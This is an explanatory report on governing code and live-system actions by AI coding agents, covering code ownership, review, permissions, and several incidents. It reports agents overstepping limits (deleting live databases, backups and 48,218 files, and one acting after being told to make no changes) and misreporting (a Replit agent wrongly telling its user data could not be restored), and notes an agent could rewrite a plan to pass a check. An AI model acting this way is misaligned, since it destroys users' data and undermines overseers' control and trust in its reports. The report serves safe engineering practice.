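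## Who owns the design of code that an agent wrote

An AI reviewer can check every change against the rule about purchase numbers, but somebody has to decide on that rule, notice when it no longer fits the system, and answer for it when payments fail. Architectural ownership means giving that job to a named person, who decides how the parts of a system fit together and answers for failures of that arrangement. Changes to the arrangement need the owner's approval, and requesting a change doesn't make someone an owner. At the online shop, the owner might be an engineer responsible for the whole path a payment takes from the website to the bank.

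Developers seem willing to take responsibility for code they didn't write. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) argues that feeling ownership of code, claiming to be its author and accepting responsibility for it can be separate judgements. It cites *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), in which the 30 participants felt less ownership of the code as AI contributed more, but stayed about as willing to answer for it in a live system. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that all four practitioners it studied hold the human responsible for the outcome. Accepting responsibility is easier than knowing the code well enough to act on it, and the same paper quotes a practitioner who says, "These days I don't read much code anymore."

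### How a repository enforces ownership

On GitHub, a team lists the owners of its code in a file called CODEOWNERS. Each line pairs part of the code with the people or teams who own it, and GitHub requests their review when a pull request (PR) changes that part. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, their approval is required only if an administrator also turns on a branch protection setting. GitHub reads the file from the branch that the PR will merge into, so a PR can't change the rules for its own approval. The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too, because a PR that edits it changes the rules for later PRs once it is merged.

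The list can stop working without anyone noticing. If an owner's account no longer exists, or lacks permission to edit the code, GitHub doesn't assign that owner. Code without an owner needs approval only from someone who has write access, so the payment service could lose its protection when an engineer leaves. The order of the lines also matters, because the last line that matches a file determines its owner. If one line gives the payments folder to the payments team and a later line gives all JavaScript files to the web team, the web team owns the JavaScript that handles payments.

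SSW recommends listing a team instead of individuals, so the list stays correct as people join and leave. This works if the team is small. GitHub requires approval from only one of the listed owners. If the shop lists its whole engineering department, anyone in the department can approve a change to the payment service, including a new hire. A better entry would be a team of the few engineers who are called when payments fail.

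GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that requires approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest code. The setting is useful when an agent keeps adding fixes after a review, but no setting can check whether the approver could explain the code.

### Three sound changes that break a design together

CODEOWNERS assigns people to files, but a design is largely how the files work together. Suppose an online shop sends each payment from its website to an order service, then to a payment service, and then to the bank. The shop takes 20 payments a second, and the bank can handle 200 requests a second from it. Over a few months, three people each ask an agent to make one of these connections more reliable. Each time, the agent changes the code to make up to three attempts instead of one.

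| Latest change | Most attempts per payment | Requests per second if the bank keeps failing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| Payment service tries the bank three times | 3 | 60 |
| Order service tries the payment service three times | 9 | 180 |
| Website tries the order service three times | 27 | 540 |

The attempts multiply because each attempt by the website sets off three by the order service, and each of those sets off three by the payment service. Each change could pass a careful review, since the code matches its description, three attempts is a modest number, and the tests pass because they simulate the service being called. The first two changes keep the load within the bank's limit, but the third raises it to nearly three times the limit without touching the code from the other two.

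On an ordinary day nobody would notice, because the first attempt usually succeeds. But when the bank has trouble for a minute, the extra requests could keep it from recovering. That would be a cascading failure, which Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines as one that grows over time through positive feedback. The numbers are plausible. awesome-everything retells an illustration from Google's book on reliability, in which three layers that each try four times send 64 attempts to a database.

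The usual advice is to wait longer before each retry and to randomize the wait. That helps with brief faults and stops all the retries from arriving together. In a long outage, though, 20 new payments still arrive every second and each still leads to 27 attempts, so the average load climbs back to 540 attempts per second unless customers or the software give up sooner.

The better solution is to decide where retries belong. *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests allowing at most one retry in services low in the chain and leaving the rest to services higher up. The current version tells teams to work out the best layer for retries. If only one of the shop's services made three attempts, the bank would never get more than 60 requests a second. According to notes by Nextpoint, Amazon also gives programs a retry allowance and slows their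 retries to a fixed rate once they have used it up. Whichever method the shop chooses, the decision covers the whole chain, so none of the three services' owners can make it alone.

The three changes could also cause customers to be charged twice. Suppose the payment service creates a new purchase number for each request it receives. That was safe when only the payment service retried. Once the order service retries as well, the payment service treats the second request as a new purchase and gives it a new number, so the bank charges the customer again. To catch this, the reviewer of the order service's change would have to know where the number is created, and that code isn't in the PR.

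People made this kind of mistake long before agents did. Agents probably make it more common, because someone can now request a retry with one chat message, and an agent working on one service may have no information about a retry that another agent added elsewhere last month. The shop could put all its retry settings in one shared file that belongs to the owner of the payment path, and have CI reject retry code anywhere else. Any new retry would then need that person's approval.

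### Approving the plan before the code exists

An engineer can most easily reject a design decision, such as adding a third retry, before the agent writes the code. In Anthropic's recommended process, the agent can read the code but can't edit it until an engineer accepts its plan. The engineer should ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and what alternatives the agent rejected. They revise the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could build the change from it. The engineer can accept a routine plan, but a higher-risk one goes to a technical lead or an architect. Later, an AI reviewer compares the finished code with the specification and the plan.

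Under the plan for the third change, the website would try the order service up to three times. The owner of the payment path could spot the problem from that detail alone, but an engineer on the website team might reasonably consider the change routine and accept the plan without telling anyone. The shop therefore needs a rule that any plan to change how services call each other goes to the owner of the whole path.

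Approving plans first can catch a bad approach, a missing requirement or a conflict with another part of the system. Comparing the code with the plan also exposes unapproved work, such as edits to files the plan doesn't name. One-line mistakes, such as the fresh purchase number, can still go unnoticed unless the plan rules them out. And if the plan is wrong, code that follows it will pass the comparison.

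Anthropic advises teams to update the plan in the same commit whenever the code departs from it. This keeps the record accurate, but an agent could depart from the plan, rewrite it to match the code, and pass the check. The owner should therefore have to approve changes to the plan too, which a team can arrange by listing the plan files in CODEOWNERS. Old documents need the same care, since an outdated internal document contributed to an incident at Amazon.

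Approving a specification doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the code. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students had agents write both the specification and the code. The median student read 30 percent of the generated code before committing it, and 15 of the 33 students read a fifth or less. One student, facing a deadline and 100,000 lines of code, felt that the project was slipping out of control. The owner of a payment service has more at stake than a student but may be just as short of time.

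Little direct evidence shows that approving specifications first makes software more reliable. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, argues that discipline in writing specifications, rather than the models' ability, limits the dependability of AI-assisted software. The paper supports this with a literature review and an illustrative four-month pilot with three teams. The practical case for approving specifications first is stronger, because correcting a paragraph takes less work than correcting a finished change.

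### How much people understand of AI-written code

An owner can make these decisions only if they understand the system. Comprehension debt is the gap between how much code a team has and how much of it the developers understand. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, defines "cognitive debt" as the loss of understanding across a whole team and "intent debt" as the lack of a written record of goals, limits and reasons. Technical debt, by contrast, refers to problems in the code itself.

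Storey gives the example of a student team building a product over a semester. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. This is one classroom anecdote. Several experiments have since measured how much individuals understand.

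In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers two programming tasks, one with AI tools and one without. The median participant completed 84 percent of the task with AI and 35 percent without it. Participants answered questions about their code immediately after each task, and the median score was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points. This is a fairly small loss for more than twice the output, but the researchers tested memory of a task that lasted at most 75 minutes, and an owner may need to remember the design a year later.

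Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find faults in code, a task closer to repair work. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java themselves and another with the help of a chat model. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in their own code, 80 percent in the AI-assisted code and 66.9 percent in the unseen code. They spent about two minutes searching their own code, two and a half on the AI-assisted code and four on the unseen code.

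Using the model saved participants about ten minutes of programming, so the lost understanding did little harm on tasks this small. Some participants expected the difference to grow with larger tasks. Participants who relied most on the model's code, and copied more of the task description into their prompts, understood the result less well. When an agent writes a whole change from a chat message, the person who approves it is probably more like someone reading unfamiliar code.

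Other studies have found similar results. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 18 graduate students passed more tests when they used GitHub's Copilot to extend an existing program, but they did not understand the program any better. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 engineers learned an unfamiliar library. Those who used AI scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the rest.

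*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on the other side. It reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended that code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between code first written with and without AI, either in how long it took to extend or in the quality of the result. So AI-assisted code isn't necessarily harder for a newcomer to work on. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and it didn't measure what the original developers understood.

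A newer study, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), does find a disadvantage to agent-written code. The researchers removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had agents write new ones. They then gave agents a follow-up task that started from either the agent-written version or the human original. Agents did worse with agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest clues were differences in input checking and error handling, which includes retries. The study didn't test how well people work with agent-written code, and the models it used are now about a year old. The choice of agent also matters, since *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that several measures of quality and maintenance varied more between agents than between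 agents and people.

### A test of ownership

A company can check whether a part of a critical system really has an owner by asking whether a named person can explain and refuse changes to it, and can repair it at night without the agent.

The owner should be able to explain what the code does when all goes well, how it can fail, and why the team chose this approach. For the retry, that includes which service retries and where the purchase number comes from. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found several that recommend a check of this kind before merging. One suggests a quarterly audit of frequently changed files to test whether two engineers can explain each one. With two, the team still has someone who understands the file when one of them leaves. The owner should answer in their own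 words, because reading out the agent's explanation does very little to show that they understand the code.

Repair matters because a team may not discover what it has forgotten until something breaks. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues says a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The figures are only an illustration, but the danger is plausible. The agent will usually be available at night and may well find the fault faster than a tired engineer, who should use it in that case. But the agent's provider could have an outage, or the company may have cut off the agent's access because it caused the fault. Even when the agent is working, somebody has to judge whether its proposed repair is safe. To test the owner's understanding, the shop can break the payment path in a practice environment and ask the owner to fix it with the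 agent switched off.

If nobody can pass these two tests, the team should hold the change back until someone has learned the code. Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write.

An owner also needs the power to refuse a change, but GitHub's default settings let others override a refusal. If a reviewer requests changes and is then unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless the team has restricted who may do so. Administrators can bypass the branch protection rules unless the rules are set to apply to them too. If the website team can merge its retry after the owner of the payment path has rejected it and gone on holiday, that owner's review is only advisory.

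## Permission to act on live systems, and the Amazon outages

Branch protection guards the shared code, but a person with the right login can change a live system without touching that code. At the online shop, an engineer with full access to the customer database could delete every account with one command. The command doesn't go through a pull request, so CI doesn't run and no reviewer checks it first. An agent with the same login can run the same command.

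Engineers need this direct route for some jobs. When payments fail at night, somebody may have to restart a machine before there is time to write and review a change. Engineers also use it to move databases and remove unused machines. Much of this work is tedious, so people are glad to hand it to an agent. The damage the agent can do then depends on its permissions.

### Controls on what an agent can do

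Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Suppose someone at the shop asks an agent in chat why payments are slow. The agent needs to read the payment service's logs, but it doesn't need to change the database, so it isn't given permission to. If it tries to delete old payment records to speed things up, the command fails.

Least privilege is tedious to maintain. People get annoyed when an agent keeps stopping for lack of access, so somebody gives it broad permissions and forgets to revoke them. Some jobs also require dangerous permissions. For example, an agent can't clean up unused machines without permission to delete machines.

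Narrow permissions are easier to set if the agent has its own account, separate from the engineer's. An agent that uses an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can, and the logs record its commands under the engineer's name. With a separate account, the organization can give the agent less access than the person using it, see which commands it ran, and revoke its access without locking anyone else out. But if the separate account has administrator permissions, it provides little benefit beyond better records.

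Short-lived credentials are passwords or access tokens that stop working after a set time, such as 15 minutes. They help when an agent or a thief finds a key that someone left in a file months earlier. They do little to prevent mistakes during the task, while the credential still works. ITPro reports that an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, far less time than a 15-minute credential would last.

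A separate test environment, such as the devboxes Stripe uses for its minions, lets the agent make mistakes safely, provided the agent can't reach live data from there. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The shop would have the same problem if its test version of the payment service contained the password to the live database.

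Actions that have to reach the live system need a gate that blocks them until a person approves. Coding agents usually have a similar check built in. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Claude Code's users can specify which actions need their permission, but some let it decide more by itself to save time. A permission prompt doesn't protect the system if a user in a hurry can switch it off. The live system can enforce a stronger gate by letting the agent's account propose a deletion but allowing only a person's account to carry it out. The agent can't access that person's credentials or change the gate's settings.

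Two people should have to agree to the most destructive commands, such as deleting a database or its backups. One can be the requester, but the other must be independent. The second person should see how much the command will delete, because "Delete accounts unused for three years" sounds reasonable, whereas "this command will delete 412,000 of 430,000 accounts" would make almost anyone stop. The approval should cover only the list of items that person saw, so if the list changes before the command runs, somebody has to look again.

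Two-person approval is slow, and the only engineer awake at three in the morning may not be able to get it. The shop could let one person act alone in an emergency, alert the rest of the team at once, and review the action the next day, but an agent shouldn't be able to declare the emergency.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the product, had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that nobody could restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This would have prevented the loss whether or not the agent obeyed Lemkin. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common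 AI coding review gap* mentions the incident as a sign that Amazon, which had an outage five months later, was not alone.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes a later case in much more detail. In February 2026 Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes machines, databases and networks to match a written description, and records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

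Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing machines, so when the agent ran Terraform, it started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources being created and stopped the run. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied his old files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed using Terraform's destroy command, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates with Amazon's own tool.

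Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Code review did not apply here, because nobody was changing the platform's code. Keeping the new site in a separate setup from the platform would have prevented the deletion, because the destroy command could then have removed only the new site. So would using an account without permission to delete the live database. A simple approval prompt probably would not have, because Grigorev had read the agent's proposal and agreed with it. He needed to see a list of everything the command would delete, including the live database. Terraform can print such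 a list, save it as a plan, and later carry out exactly that plan.

Grigorev now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself, and his agent no longer executes anything. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in Amazon's cloud. He points out that a command can still switch it off, so it mainly guards against accidents. An agent with permission to remove the protection could do so to finish its task.

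His new process gives up much of the time the agent was saving him. A company with more staff could keep more of that time by letting the agent work freely in a test account and having a second engineer approve the plan for the live account.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

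Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said the event was brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and led no customers to contact the company. Amazon attributed the fault to a misconfigured role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected".

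Amazon and the newspaper agree that Cost Explorer went down and that an AI tool was involved, but they disagree about the cause. Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence. The account of the deletion comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources, and TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it in its statement.

The two sides also disagree about a second event. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Other employees said the second involved a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", but The Decoder also quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in an internal system.

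Arguing over whether to blame the user or the AI is of limited use because, if the newspaper's account is right, both the broad role and the agent's choice to delete the environment contributed. An engineer with the same role who was trying to fix a problem in a cost report might never have thought of deleting the whole environment. People can hold excess permissions for years without using them because they know what not to touch, but an agent may not know. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if that is right, an agent may make different mistakes than a person would.

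Amazon said in its defence that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That is a good argument for controls that apply to people and AI agents alike. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped either one, and so would a second approver who saw what was about to be deleted. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers involved didn't need the second approval that would normally be required. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI.

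By default, Kiro also asks for authorisation before acting. The user can change that setting, and Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the engineer had. If the engineer had left it on, they may have approved the deletion without understanding what it would do, as Grigorev did.

After the event, Amazon added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder thinks this is hard to reconcile with blaming the user, but companies often add a control after a person makes a mistake, and an error that one person can make alone is also a weakness in the system. More importantly, as The Stack points out, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The engineer who gave Kiro the task shouldn't count as one. It's also unclear whether the peer approves each command or only the engineer's entry to the live system.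 A peer who approves an hour of access to repair a cost report hasn't agreed to delete anything.

Peer review also requires reviewers to read the changes. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's opinion about code, but reviewers who have stopped reading code changes are unlikely to read long lists of commands.

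### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had a bad week. It suffered four high-severity incidents, the Financial Times reported, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The most detailed figures come from internal documents seen by Business Insider, which NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* summarises. They cover two of the incidents:

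| | March 2 | March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What shoppers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No access to checkout, account details or prices, for about six hours |
| Reported loss | 120,000 orders | 6.3 million orders |
| Reported cause | Partly Amazon's AI tool Q | A change to the live system made outside the formal documentation and approval process |

Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. According to Amazon, an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't identify the incident or give figures for lost orders, but Q's reported role suggests it was the March 2 outage. If so, the outage involving the AI tool accounted for about 2 percent of the orders lost in the two outages, and the other 98 percent were lost in an outage where somebody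 had bypassed change control.

Amazon and the news outlets that saw its internal documents also disagree about the longer pattern of incidents. Roytburg reports that a document for a March 10 meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes another line, which lists as one contributing factor new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

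Somebody may have deleted the sentence to correct a mistake in a draft, or because it was accurate but embarrassing. The remaining conflict is smaller than the headlines suggest, because Amazon's reply covers one week of outages, while the deleted sentence covered at least two quarters. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected part of its first report.

Limiting the AI tool's permissions would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the tool only gave advice and a person with legitimate access acted on it. An independent reviewer who knew how the system currently worked might have caught the error. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake have "broader impact than it should have". Letting each engineer's account change only one country's store at a time would limit the damage from bad advice, whatever its source, to one store. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance,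 which should fix the advice in question. But a large company has many old pages, and an AI tool can draw on one that the team has long known to ignore.

Requiring more reviewers would not by itself have helped with the March 5 outage, because the change never reached a reviewer. The live system has to reject any change that arrives without a record of approval. If engineers can release a change without that record, the formal process depends on everyone remembering and choosing to follow it, and eventually someone won't.

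### The 90-day reset

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail business. According to NDTV, the plan was a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says these include ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, and to use an internal tool for documentation and approval and an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules.

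Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, both "deterministic and agentic". Deterministic checks follow fixed rules and give the same answer every time, while agentic ones use AI. A fixed rule is the better choice for controlling changes to the live system when it is sufficient. Applying a rule such as "Reject any change without two recorded approvals" takes no judgement, and nobody can get an exception by arguing for one. An AI check is more useful for questions that no simple rule covers, such as whether a change contradicts the design.

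Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That seems to contradict some of the coverage, such as TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, which lists senior human oversight of code changes as a new requirement. But the denial is compatible with the reset as Business Insider described it, because the reset depended on which system a change affected, not on whether anyone had used AI.

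Sorting changes by the system they affect is also a better rule than sorting them by whether AI was involved. An AI-assisted change is hard to define. The engineer who followed the wiki advice may have typed the whole change by hand, and an engineer who wanted to skip extra approval could avoid mentioning the AI. If Amazon's account is right, a rule for AI-assisted changes would probably have missed the outage that led to 6.3 million lost orders.

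A second review seems a reasonable bet for systems that take orders and payments. Suppose, for illustration, that each lost order cost Amazon $1, which puts the loss from an outage like the one on March 5 at $6.3 million. Suppose also that the first reviewer catches 40 percent of faults and the second catches 40 percent of the rest. For a change that would cause such an outage, a second review would save an average of 0.60 × 0.40 × $6.3 million, or about $1.5 million. At $50 for half an hour of an engineer's time, it pays for itself if more than about one change in 30,000 is that bad. This estimate leaves out any losses from waiting for the review. It also assumes that the second reviewer reads as carefully as the first, when both may relax because someone else is checking.

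If the reset began with the meeting on March 10, it would have ended in early June. There seems to be no public account of how many faults the second reviewers caught, how much slower releases became, or which rules Amazon kept. Without that information, we can tell what Amazon's managers thought the problem was, but not whether they were right. In October, the memo *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) still urged Amazon's engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible.

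### Surveys of AI-related outages

A few well-known cases can't show how common such failures are. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey that tried to measure this, published in October 2026 by the debugging company Undo. It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81 percent said their organisation had had an incident or outage in the past six months linked to its use of AI coding tools.

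Other surveys found similar figures. New Relic found that, over six months, 82 percent of the companies it surveyed had at least one failure tied to AI-generated code. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* bases that figure on a survey of 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States, and one in four respondents reported a complete outage caused directly by AI-generated code.

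All three sponsors sell products that companies might buy if they are worried about AI-written code. Undo sells debugging tools, New Relic sells monitoring and Qodo sells AI review. This gives each company a reason to ask questions that produce alarming numbers, though it doesn't make the answers false. The answers also depend on what people believe caused an incident, and the disagreement at Amazon shows that informed people can differ widely about the same outage.

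The bigger problem is that the surveys count companies that had at least one incident. Large companies make so many changes that nearly all of them will have one. In the Financial Conduct Authority's data from 2019, before coding agents, 1.6 percent of changes caused an incident. At that rate, a company has an 80 percent chance of at least one incident after only 100 changes:

1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

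The 81 percent in Undo's survey is about what one would expect if each company had made 100 AI-assisted changes in six months and those changes were as risky as the ones British financial firms were making in 2019. Many large companies probably made thousands, in which case the survey would be compatible with AI-assisted changes being safer. The survey can't show whether they are safer or riskier, because it doesn't report how many changes the companies made or how often their other changes failed.

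Respondents to Undo's survey said that 35 percent of AI-generated code reaches the live system before their engineers fully understand it, and 93 percent of respondents said that an AI hallucination, meaning a confident but false answer, had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. This is a reason to worry about letting an agent repair a live system unsupervised, because an agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis can turn a small fault into a deleted database. In New Relic's survey, 94 percent of leaders rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at the time of review, although most of their companies had also seen it fail later.

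The wording of the questions also affects which incidents get counted. Undo asked about incidents linked to the use of AI coding tools, which would include Grigorev's deleted database and the advice from the outdated wiki. A question about failures tied to AI-generated code would leave out both, since neither involved a fault in AI-written code. To measure its own risk, a company should keep separate counts of faulty code, bad advice and commands run directly on live systems, and divide each by the number of times people used AI in that way. Better code review would mainly reduce the count of faulty code.

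## Staged release and rollback

Some faulty changes will get past every reviewer, so a company also needs to limit the damage they do once they are live. A staged release limits how many people a fault reaches, and a rollback limits how long it lasts. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, points out that releasing software gradually doesn't make a fault less likely.

### How a team widens and withdraws a release

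The first group in a staged release is often called a canary, after the birds coal miners used to detect gas. It consists of real users because a test environment never matches the live system exactly, as Google's *Canarying Releases* explains.

The team compares the new version with the old one over the same period. Comparing it with yesterday's figures is riskier, because a sale or a slow bank could have changed the failure rate since then. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes how CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, starts fresh copies of the old version alongside the new one, because a program that has just started uses memory differently from one that has been running for days.

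Then the team waits and watches. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, AWS typically waits at least an hour after releasing to the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions, and two to four hours after each later wave. AWS also waits for a minimum number of requests, because an hour in which no customer uses the new code doesn't test it.

Waiting to check each release gets harder as the number of changes grows. Google advises testing only one release at a time on a first group, because overlapping tests make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. A team that merges 48 changes a day to one service and watches each release for an hour must put at least two changes in each release. If coding agents double the number of changes, the team must put four in each release or watch each release for only half an hour. The team may be tempted to skip the wait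 instead, which AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists as a bad practice.

A team can also control exposure with a feature switch. It installs the new code everywhere with the feature turned off, then turns it on for a growing share of customers. If something goes wrong, the team can turn the feature off without rolling back the software, as AWS's *Implement change* notes. But the switch only controls the code behind it. If an agent adds the retry behind a switch but also edits a function that every payment uses, turning off the retry leaves that edit running. A reviewer should check for changes that the switch doesn't control.

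Software can also roll back a release automatically. At CloudKitchens, a failed check in the top category triggers an immediate rollback. A failure in the middle category alerts an engineer, who decides whether to roll back, and one in the lowest is only recorded. A check moves up as it proves reliable. The company used to roll back after any failed check, but unreliable measurements caused many needless rollbacks and annoyed its engineers. Google warns that people may ignore or disable a noisy system, and recommends no more than about a dozen measures that closely reflect what users experience, such as failed or slow requests.

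CloudKitchens reports that staged releases blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82 percent more than in the previous quarter. The number of staged releases grew by only 28 percent, so the number blocked per staged release rose by about 42 percent. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to better checks, although a rise in faulty code would have had the same effect. The navigation company Waze estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

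The release system can fail, so teams need to rehearse rollback. In September 2020, Microsoft meant to send an update for its login service to an internal test group, but a defect in the release system sent it to every group at once. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that Microsoft knew within five minutes that something was wrong. The automatic rollback then failed because the release system's records were corrupt, so engineers had to change the settings by hand. Microsoft afterwards held broader and more frequent rollback drills. Anthropic advises companies to make rollback a single command and the "most rehearsed path in the pipeline", with regular practice in a test environment.

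### How much harm a small release prevents

A team can estimate the harm from a faulty release as

requests per second × share exposed × added failure rate × seconds until reversal.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second, and a new version makes an extra 5 percent of them fail:

| Share of traffic on the new version | Reversed after 10 minutes | Reversed after an hour |
|---|---|---|
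| 1% | 3,000 failed requests | 18,000 failed requests |
| 100% | 300,000 failed requests | 1,800,000 failed requests |

Being able to roll back a release quickly matters as much as starting with a small group. Before CloudKitchens adopted staged releases, its engineers could take more than an hour to find the faulty release and roll it back by hand.

The figures in the table apply only if the team notices the fault equally quickly in both cases, but a fault in a small release is easier to overlook. With 1 percent of traffic exposed, the extra failures raise the service's overall failure rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Google therefore recommends tracking failures separately for each version, so that the new version's 5 percent failure rate stands out.

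In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to everyone at once. The update made CrowdStrike's software on Windows computers try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, the update had caused more than 8 million computers to restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair those that had, and it took until July 29 for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

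If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of those computers, about 80,000 would have crashed. Even a short pause before the wider release would probably have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the update.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update was a configuration change, which took a faster route. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch had existed since February. Tests and four earlier updates hadn't exposed it because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read that value. CrowdStrike now releases configuration updates to successively larger groups and waits after each release.

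CrowdStrike's account doesn't attribute the fault to an AI agent, but the same gap could let an agent's mistake through. When someone asks an agent in chat for a higher retry limit, they are asking it to change a setting. If the company stages only its code, that change might reach every machine at once.

### Faults that a small group doesn't reveal

A first group is good at exposing common faults and poor at exposing rare ones. In the example above, 1 percent of the traffic comes to 60,000 requests in ten minutes. If a fault occurs once in ten million requests, the chance that it appears at least once in the first group is

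1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. After a full release, the same fault would appear every 17 minutes on average. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it beforehand, the team would have to keep the first group at 1 percent for about three and a half days. That may be worthwhile if the fault could wipe a customer's account, but it would be excessive for a page that occasionally needs reloading.

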